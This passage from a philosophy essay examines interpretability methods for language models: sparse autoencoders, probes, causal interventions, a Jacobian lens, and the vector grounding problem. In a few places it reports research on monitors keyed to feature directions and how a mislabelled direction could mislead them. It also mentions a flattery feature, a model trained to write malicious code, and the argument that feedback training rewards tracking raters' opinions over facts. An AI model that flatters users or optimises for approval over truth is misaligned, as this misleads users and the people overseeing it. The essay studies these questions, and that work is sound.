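Interpreters often look for directions in a state space instead of compact regions. To measure how far a pattern extends in the direction (0.8, −0.6), we use those two numbers as weights, as the sonar network's alarm unit does. The pattern (0.7, 0.3) has a reading of 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. To strengthen the direction by 0.2, we add 0.2 × (0.8, −0.6) to the pattern, which gives (0.86, 0.18) and raises the reading to 0.58. To remove the direction, we subtract 0.38 × (0.8, −0.6), which leaves about (0.40, 0.53) and a reading of 0. Because the direction has a length of 1, the reading changes by exactly the multiple we add or subtract. The alarm sounds when the reading exceeds 0.1, so it sounds for the original and strengthened patterns but not after the removal.

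Directions fit easily into Churchland's picture, since all the points with a reading above some threshold along a direction form a region. Directions also allow for differences of degree within that region.

Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units might stand for properties such as *red* or *vertical edge*. This became harder to believe as networks grew. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the now common hypothesis that networks encode features in superposition, as nearly perpendicular directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more such directions than it has dimensions, so a layer could encode far more features than it has units, though the features would interfere with one another to some degree.

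Sparse auto-encoders let researchers find such features without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activation vectors after encoding each one in a middle layer where almost every unit is at zero. Chalmers describes how Templeton and colleagues applied this method in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Their largest auto-encoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half the units seemed to correspond to something people could interpret. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction in the model, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

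The labels are less certain than this example suggests. Claude itself interpreted the units, and other bridges could activate the Golden Gate unit. Another unit was active when the model flattered its user, but Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. That unit may reflect a habit of the model rather than something it represents.

The number of features also depends on the experimenter's choices. An auto-encoder may find a single feature with one setting and several more specific ones with another. Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume that one of these decompositions must be the true one, since one may be useful for controlling a model and another for detecting deception. This conclusion fits Rockwell's pragmatic pluralism, but it fits less easily with Churchland's map theory. In that theory, a region's content depends on its relations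 to all the other regions, so dividing one bridge feature into five produces a different map.

Williams and colleagues also warn that researchers use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. "The Golden Gate feature" can mean a direction in Claude's activations or the bridge that the direction supposedly represents. We can learn a lot about the direction and still be wrong about what it represents.

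### The step from a reading to a content

Suppose a company finds a direction that is active whenever a model processes text about fraud in a set of test documents. The company labels the direction *fraud* and installs a monitor that raises an alert whenever the reading exceeds 0.5. Finding the direction only involves measuring a correlation, which requires no theory of content. But by using the monitor this way, the company assumes claim (a), that a region is sufficient for a content, because it treats every reading above 0.5 as a thought about fraud, even in documents unlike those in the test.

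The monitor only requires claim (a) to hold for one network with fixed weights and one range of inputs. Researchers can test this by trying new inputs, and the claim may fail if a feature's meaning shifts with context. But when the direction responds to a document about an ordinary bankruptcy, we can't tell from the correlation whether the model has mistaken the bankruptcy for fraud or the direction has represented financial trouble all along.

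Landau and Keren think machine-learning researchers often pass over this difficulty because they use the word "representation" more loosely than philosophers do. A network can be very good at learning useful internal encodings without having representations in the philosophers' sense. To show that it has them, they say, one would have to identify the vehicles, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and describe what they do inside the model.

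Assigning meanings systematically doesn't solve the problem either. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, interpret each position in a vector as a property and work out how a network's operations preserve or combine those properties. But they treat whether the vectors really stand for anything as a separate question, and what would make them do so as another.

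### Harding's three tests

Harding proposes three conditions that a layer or other part of a network must meet to represent a property:

- **Information:** its activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

A very small network shows why the first condition isn't enough. It tells cows from camels, answering *cow* when its output exceeds 1. The activation of one hidden unit, h1, depends on the animal, and that of the other, h2, depends on the background. The output is 2·h1, so h2 has no effect on it.

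| Picture | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cow on sand | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Camel on grass | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

A probe that outputs *grass* when h2 is above 0.5 identifies the background correctly in every picture. But for the picture of the cow on grass, changing h2 from 1 to 0 leaves the network's output at 1.8, while changing h1 from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.2 and changes the answer to *camel*. The layer carries perfect information about the background, but the network doesn't use it for this task.

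The distances are misleading too. Grass and sand don't have separate regions here, because the rest of the network treats them alike, however clearly a probe can separate them. Yet the cow on grass is 0.8 from the camel on grass and 1 from the cow on sand, so the patterns are closer when the backgrounds match than when the animals match. Someone who looked only at the layout would wrongly conclude that the background matters more than the animal in this network.

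#### Testing for use

Harding proposes testing whether a network uses information about a property by reducing that information and checking whether the network does worse. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 95 per cent to a picture having a grass background, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. An intervention that lowers the probability to 50 per cent raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. If the network uses the information about the background, it should then perform worse.

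The intervention must also leave other information intact. Harding's example is BERT, an early language model, filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". We might suspect that it uses information about which nouns are singular, remove that information, and find that BERT now gives the two words equal probability. But if we have also scrambled its information about the sentence's grammatical structure, we don't know which change caused the result.

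A researcher can make the same mistake with the animal network. Suppose the researcher has only the pictures of the cow on grass and the camel on sand, and calls the difference between their patterns, (0.8, 1), the background direction. Subtracting it from the cow's pattern leaves (0.1, 0), and the output falls from 1.8 to 0.2. The output falls because the direction also includes the difference between the animals, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network relied on the grass. With all four pictures, the average difference between grass and sand is (0, 1), and subtracting it does not change the output.

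We don't know in advance how the later layers of a large network decode a given layer, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. She requires the intervention to work against every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. For example, if the later layers could decode only linearly, we should consider only linear probes. She considers it an open question which probes are plausible in general.

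Researchers changed the Othello network's activations so that a probe detected a white piece on a certain square instead of a black one. The network's moves were then consistent with a white piece there. This is much better evidence than the probe's result alone, because it shows that the information the probe detects affects the network's moves.

#### Testing for error

If fog reduces h1 to 0.3 for one picture of a cow, the output is 0.6 and the network labels the picture *camel*. Raising h1 to 0.9 increases the output to 1.8 and makes the label correct. According to Harding's test, h1 misrepresented the animal, because correcting it improved the output. No change to h2 could have corrected the label.

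*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions for information and use but doesn't require the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding requires it on the grounds that representation should explain a network's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The paper replies that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a limited task. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high, for example, can still be used to keep a room at a steady temperature. Accuracy and error alone therefore don't explain success and failure. Chalmers also treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a requirement on a good theory of content, not as something that determines what a particular state represents.

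These are reasons not to infer an error from every failure. But if we drop the condition altogether, we lose a way to decide whether the supposed fraud direction misclassified a bankruptcy or never represented fraud. The test works best when the task supplies a standard of correctness, as it does for cows and camels, and is harder to apply to a model writing a poem.

### When interventions succeed too easily

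*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions, which were supposed to remedy the weakness of probes, can have a similar weakness. The paper examines causal abstraction, an approach according to which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

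One of their tasks uses prompts such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Ann". A simple algorithm for this has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. To test whether a model uses the algorithm, researchers run the model on this prompt and on "Cara and Dan found a key. Cara gave it to". They then replace the part of the first run's activations that supposedly contains the variable with the same part from the second run. If the model works like the algorithm, it should now answer "Ben". The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

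The variable may be spread across many units, so researchers convert the activations into a new set of numbers with an *alignment map*, swap some of those numbers, and convert the result back. Most earlier work allowed only linear maps, such as a rotation of the axes. Sutter and colleagues also allowed nonlinear maps, which were small neural networks.

With no limit on the map's complexity, any network can provably be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different patterns in every layer, every layer must be able to give rise to every output, and the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the network's layers. The network must also solve the task. The match is possible because each pattern identifies its input completely, so someone who knows the required answers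 can build a map flexible enough to make every swap end in a pattern that gives the right one.

Such maps also exist in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training, when the parameters were random and the models couldn't do the task, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, less accurately after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with this model's own, and came close to 100 per cent only when the model was fully trained.

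In another task, a network with three layers of 16 units had to judge whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Nonlinear maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even when that network was untrained. One of the three algorithms stayed near 50 per cent whichever map the researchers used, apparently because their nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work for new inputs. However, the researchers measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to train the maps, so the problem isn't purely theoretical.

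A successful swap is therefore weak evidence when the map is complicated enough to perform the computation itself. Researchers can avoid this by using only linear maps, and there is some justification for doing so. As Baker and colleagues explain, the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder can extract it. Linear decoding is a rough test of whether information is in a form that later stages can readily use. But there is good evidence that networks encode some properties nonlinearly, and linear maps would miss these. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, which is another form of Harding's problem about plausible probes.

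Churchland could partly answer this by denying that points scattered across the state space form a region just because a nonlinear map places them close together. But this answer faces the same difficulty as Shea's clusters, since a network's own later layers may respond in the same way to patterns that are far apart.

### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic avoid some of this freedom by deriving their map from the model's behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) concerns the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't mention them. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it keeps a vector that every layer reads and updates. It uses the final version to score each possible next token.

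Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the vector at an earlier layer would alter the final vectors, and hence the scores, at that point in the text and later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get one linear map for each layer, which they call the Jacobian lens. For example, if a small push in one direction raises the score for "bridge" at a rate of 3 in one prompt and 1 in another, the average rate is 2. Applying the lens to an activation vector gives a ranking of the words that the vector would, on average, dispose the model to say.

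Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and it counted to five. At intermediate layers, the lens also ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a model that others had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

Interventions suggest that the model uses these directions. When they were suppressed, it could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active. Removing these directions largely reversed the improvement.

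They could also swap a vector's readings on two of the directions without changing the part of the vector at right angles to both. This can only partly meet Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other information alone. The lens has a direction for every token, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so some of the other directions must overlap with the two that change.

The lens averages a direction's effect across prompts, so it mainly picks out directions whose effects are fairly consistent across contexts. If a direction raised the score for "bridge" at a rate of 4 in half the prompts and lowered it at the same rate in the other half, the average would be 0 and the lens would not pick it out. A restricted version of claim (a) is most likely to hold for directions with consistent effects.

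Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of which brain processes are available for reasoning and report, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. They are studying their own company's models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provide an outside commentary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They say that the Anthropic report changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions.

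A lens labels a direction by the word that direction makes the model likely to produce, so even a perfect lens would not settle what the direction represents. The label "done" could mean that the model represents the counting as finished, or only that it is ready to produce the word "done". The experiments on reasoning and behaviour make the second explanation less plausible, because they show effects beyond a single word.

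### From features to beliefs and goals

Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts leaves out what we most want to know about an AI system. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to distinguish beliefs from goals, since expecting a war is very different from trying to start one. He therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. The long-term aim is a *thought log* that records a system's most important attitudes as they change.

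Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Causal tracing finds the activations that matter most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can then alter the relevant layer so that the model outputs "Rome" instead, and even generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the altered model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could make this connection.

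Feng and colleagues have made progress with combining concepts. In their small invented worlds, one probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. In a simplified example, the vectors for Greg and Italy might both contain a 1 in a certain position, while those for Anna and Peru both contain a 2. These matches show that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in Peru. They link concepts in the way that the memory of the three red tomatoes seemed to require.

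Chalmers agrees with Paul and Patricia Churchland that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and expects researchers to refine or replace them. He allows for *generalized propositional attitudes*, which needn't have objects structured like sentences. A mouse's map of its surroundings would count, and so might a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. He also denies that attributing attitudes to a network requires a language of thought. But he still thinks we need something like goals and models of the world to explain why a system acts as it does.

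Churchland could accept much of this as the new vocabulary he predicted, but he would presumably object to treating an entry such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" as a literal description of the network's state. Chalmers locates a network's active judgments in its activations but its standing beliefs in its weights, so a log based only on activations will miss much of what the system believes.

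### Two readings of a successful intervention

Suppose researchers amplify the Golden Gate direction and Claude starts writing about the bridge. An eliminativist can take this as evidence that the researchers have found a vehicle with a definite role in producing the model's output. On this view, the words "Golden Gate Bridge" are a gloss, in Egan's sense, that helps us keep track of what the direction does. The direction also responds to other bridges, which suggests that the gloss is slightly wrong, but this matters little because researchers can describe the direction and its effects in numbers without the gloss.

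A joint-relation theorist can accept the same experiment but will say that it changed only one term of a relation. On this account, representing the bridge is a relation among the network, its inputs and the world. Amplifying the direction shows how much the result depends on the network, but not that the network's activity is all there is to representing the bridge. Like the stimulation experiments on animals, this experiment left everything else unchanged, so it can't exclude the joint-relation reading.

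The eliminativist's reading may be enough for controlling a model. An engineer who wants Claude to stop mentioning the bridge can reduce the activity in that direction without deciding what it represents. A monitor that reports a model's thoughts depends much more on the direction being labelled correctly. Suppose a direction labelled *honesty* really responds to formal language. Amplifying it might make the model's answers more formal, and people might judge those answers more honest, so the intervention would seem to confirm the label. Researchers would have to test the direction on informal honest answers and formal lies to discover the mistake.

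## What are the body and environment of a trained network?

Rockwell's examples involve creatures with hands and kidneys. To apply his account to a language model, we have to decide what takes the place of the body and the world, but we don't have to assume that the model has a mind. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what a network's states are about and leave open whether it understands anything. The joint-relation account can likewise claim only that representing something is a relation among a network's internal state, the things it acts through and the things it acts on.

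### Five candidates

**Training data.** A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a very large collection of text, and training adjusts its weights based on its errors. The influence runs one way, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The model has no contact with the text after training, so the text is more like a person's past than her surroundings.

A later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, differs in that the model and its human raters influence each other to some extent. The raters rank several of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the second network scores its answers higher. The raters' choices therefore change the model, and the model's answers determine what the raters have to choose from.

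The prompt is the text that the model receives before it produces its next token. It is more like sensory stimulation than like an environment, because the sentence "There is a fire in the kitchen" affects the model in the same way whether or not there is a fire.

**Users.** Unlike a training text, a user responds to what the model writes. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), researchers gave models the first five turns of a dialogue and compared the turn each model wrote next with every earlier turn. The models also adapted their language to the dialogue, in ways that depended on which speaker they were replacing. If a user then changes her wording in response, she and the model are influencing each other.

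**Tools.** Many models can search the web, edit files or run programs by producing text in a set format. A file where a model keeps notes for later is much like Otto's notebook. Rockwell might say that a search tool, like the hammer that breaks, is part of the system while it works and becomes an object in the system's world when it returns an error message.

**A robot body.** In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot gives it no new ability to refer to things if the model only translates instructions into commands for another system. They contrast this setup with recent vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language, robot joint positions and records of the robot's movements. Some of these models' internal states persist through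 training because they help the robot choose actions that succeed.

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, sets a higher standard. He thinks a system's words are connected to the world only if it could pass a robotic version of the Turing test, in which it must both talk and act like a person. *"Body Awareness"?* accepts that a robot's words are grounded if it can pick out and interact with the things they refer to, but calls such grounding completely trivial in a toy system.

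### What happens in a single pass

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it produces. The layers update the latest token's vector and draw on vectors stored from earlier tokens, which I will call the stored context. A program then chooses the next token using the model's scores and, often, a random number.

Suppose the pass has reached layer 20 of 40. The weights, the activations at layer 20 and the stored context then determine everything that happens in the remaining layers. If the Golden Gate Bridge collapsed at that moment, the scores would be the same. A brain differs because light and sound keep reaching it while it works.

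Within a pass, then, a defender of the joint-relation account can claim only that the world helps determine what the computation is about, not that it helps carry out the computation.

### How passes form a loop

Over many passes, the world can also affect the computation. Suppose a model keeps a warehouse stocked. Each morning it receives the number of boxes in stock and orders enough to bring the total to 100. The boxes arrive the same day, and customers buy 30 each day. If there are 40 boxes on Monday morning, the model orders 60, and 70 remain in the evening. On Tuesday it therefore receives 70 as its input and orders 30, which again leaves 70 in the evening.

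Now suppose a fault in the ordering tool halves every order. On Monday the model still orders 60 boxes, but only 30 arrive, and 40 remain after the day's sales. On Tuesday it receives the number 40 and orders 60 again, and the same thing happens every day.

The model's passes on Monday are identical in the two cases. We have to mention the tool to explain why its activations differ on Tuesday. The tool has the same role here as the motor in the one-neuron agent. The model and the warehouse take turns instead of changing each other continuously, but they still form a coupled system. A defender of claim (b) can reply, as Rupert would, that the tool is only a cause of Tuesday's activations.

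### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A conversation can also change how a model treats information it already has. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked in Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, for a direction that separates true answers from false ones.

They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activations as the model processed the answer, then trained a linear probe on 90 per cent of the general questions and tested it on the rest. The probe's margin for a question is its score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. On the question about sound, for example, scores of 2 for "No" and −1 for "Yes" would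 give a margin of 3. A negative margin means the false answer lies further in the "factual" direction.

In a first test, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margins on other science questions became negative. The probe might have detected which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. So the researchers trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day instructions, to find a direction that separated true from false answers in both cases.

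They then gave the model two ready-made conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, it discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new probe's margins on general questions stayed roughly the same, but its margins on questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

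| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

One could dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are correct, so the result for chakras is easier to interpret.

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness. When the script was an argument between two models, the direction flipped back and forth with the part Gemma was playing. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which need not mean that its beliefs have changed. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

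The direction may always have represented what the current speaker holds to be true, in which case "factual" was the wrong label. The opposite-day training doesn't rule this out, because someone playing that game still knows the right answers.

Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, in the activations just before an answer, and shifted the activations along it. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made "No" more likely. For questions about consciousness, however, the shift had similar effects before and after the conversation.

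The study covers only a few conversations. The researchers also read the first direction after the model had received an answer, so they couldn't show that the model used that direction to choose an answer.

### Has the whole internal state changed?

These results count against claim (a) when it concerns a region in one layer, but not against claim (b). The stored context has changed, and it is inside the network, like the added unit that kept its neighbour switched off. For example, suppose a later layer multiplies a reading of 0.6 by a number from the stored context. If a conversation changes that number from 1 to −1, the result changes from 0.6 to −0.6.

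The ready-made conversations make this clearer, because the text reversed the direction even though there was no user and another model had written one of the scripts. The reversal depended on what had entered the model's context. This resembles the recorded walk played to a brain in a vat.

None of this establishes claim (b) either. To test it, we would need to keep the complete internal state the same while changing what is outside.

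### A real warehouse and a simulated one

Suppose we connect one copy of the stock-keeping model to a real warehouse and another to a program that simulates one. On Tuesday both receive the number 70, have identical activations and stored context, and order 30 boxes. The real warehouse then sends out a lorry, while the simulation only changes a number in a computer's memory.

If claim (a) is true, the two copies represent the same thing, because their activations fall in the same regions. If claim (b) is true, they are in the same state, and the boxes only help cause one copy's input. On the joint-relation account, the two copies are in different states, since one state includes boxes and shelves and the other includes a program. Rockwell could say that the simulation is the second copy's world, as he said that the machine connected to the brain in a vat is the brain's world.

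The possibility of error is a reason to distinguish their contents. Suppose rain ruins 20 of the real boxes overnight and nobody corrects the count. The first copy receives the number 70 when only 50 usable boxes remain. If its state is about the boxes, it is mistaken. In the simulation, the stock is whatever number the program has stored, and there are no boxes for the second copy to be wrong about.

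But this assumes that the second copy's state is about the simulation. If the model learned its job in real warehouses, Shea could say that both copies represent real boxes, and that the second is like a pilot in a flight simulator. If the model learned only from simulations, the more natural conclusion is that it represents simulated stock, even when we connect a copy to a real warehouse.

Suppose we disconnect the second copy from the simulation and connect it to the real warehouse, without changing any of its activations. On the joint-relation account, its state changes at once. On Shea's account, its content changes later, and only if real deliveries begin to shape how it works. According to claim (b), its state doesn't change until it receives a different input. We can't choose between these answers by asking the model, because identical internal states produce identical replies.

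### Do vectors learned from text refer to anything?

A language model trained only on text has had no contact with boxes, real or simulated. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the computer to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and finds that each string of characters leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask how a neural network's vectors can be about the world if the network has only processed text. They call this the *vector grounding problem*.

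Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands communicate through an underwater telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus intercepts their messages, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Because it has never encountered a coconut or a tree, its messages may seem to have only the meaning that the castaways give them.

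Coelho Mollo and Millière reply with their own thought experiment, in which implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link words to sights and movements in great detail, but, like a language model, it would have learned from records of other people's contact with the world. The recordings contain more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is a difference of degree. Linking words to stored sights also doesn't explain what makes those sights about anything.

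The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that a state refers to something if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carries that information. The paper argues that language models can meet both conditions without a body or any input except text.

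For the first condition, they point out that the world has shaped what people write. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned about it from others. For the second, they appeal mainly to human feedback. If raters reward accurate answers, training preserves internal states that carry information about the facts. They suggest more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough, for example when a model can predict legal moves in a board game only by keeping track of the pieces.

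Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the case for this kind of theory comes from animals. A frog whose detector failed to track flies went hungry, whereas a language model succeeds by satisfying human raters, so its connection to the world derives from theirs. An example supports this objection. Suppose raters are mistaken about 5 of 100 questions. Training would favour a model that tracks their opinions, which wins their approval 100 times, over one that tracks the facts, which wins it 95 times.

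This weakens the argument from human feedback but doesn't refute it. Selection leaves a similar uncertainty about the frog, whose detector may represent flies or only small dark moving things. The objection also doesn't apply when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a program has to pass a test or a robot has to lift a cup.

Cojocariu has a more basic disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière. He thinks a cat stalking a mouse is connected to the mouse without any representational content, and that a child is connected to cats in this way before she learns the word "cat". On his view, language builds on these encounters. If he is right, no test conducted entirely in words can distinguish a model that is connected to the world from one that is only very good at language.

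*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Reference gives someone interpreting a network a standard for judging error, because we can say that a state misrepresents the stock only if the state is about the stock.

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, their theory doesn't support claim (c), because on their theory the world is related to a state only through the state's history, as a boot is to the footprint it made.

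### Can feedback create content?

If representational content requires a history, a system that appeared by chance should have no content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. Landau and Keren explain that, on Shea's view, this "Swampman" would have no settled representational content at first. It would acquire content as it interacted with its surroundings, learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure.

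We can imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of the trained stock-keeping model. It would order the right number of boxes on its first day, with the same activations as the trained model. According to Shea, those activations would not yet represent boxes in a settled way. They could come to do so if feedback from deliveries then helped to preserve the weights that worked.

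Most models' weights don't change while people use them, so it is less clear what feedback could stabilise after training. One possibility is a file of notes. Suppose the stock-keeping model keeps notes that lead to successful orders and deletes the others. After a month, the file contains a note that deliveries arrive a day late before holidays. Success has stabilised this note and the way the model uses it, even though the weights haven't changed.

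The joint-relation account has an advantage here, because the learner is the model together with its file. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content in such a system is the original model, the temporary state of the whole arrangement, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways. A defender of claim (b) could say that the note affects the model only when it enters the stored context, but would then have to treat the lesson as stored outside the model between uses.

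Feedback alone may be too weak a requirement. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until they guide successful behaviour. If feedback is enough, a controller that keeps an oven at 200 degrees might represent temperature. Some philosophers would accept this, but it suggests that very simple systems can have content in this sense.

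### What should an interpreter record?

Williams and colleagues leave open whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs from the environment, to behaviour, or to something else. Interpreters who don't want to assume an answer should therefore record more than activations.

| What to record | What it helps to establish | Which account requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, and the activations in every layer | What the model can do with its present input | Both |
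| The stored context and any random numbers | Why the same reading can have different effects | Both; claim (b) fails without the stored context |
| The results of interventions at several points in a conversation | Whether a direction keeps the same effect | Neither by definition, but anyone who relies on claim (a) needs them |
| The training data and what earned a reward | What training selected the states to track | Neither by definition, but Shea's theory of content does |
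| The source of each input, such as a user, a sensor or a simulation | What the state is connected to now | The joint-relation account |
| The effects of outputs on files, people and objects | How the model helps to produce its later inputs | The joint-relation account |

Eliminativists may also want to know where the inputs came from, to find out which regions respond to what. But they treat this information as evidence about the state, while joint-relation theorists think it describes part of the state.

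The records that the joint-relation account needs are the easiest to lose. An interpreter who has the weights, the software and the exact text that a model processed can run the model again and recover its activations, apart from small rounding differences. But she can't find out how many usable boxes were on the shelves that morning unless someone counted them.
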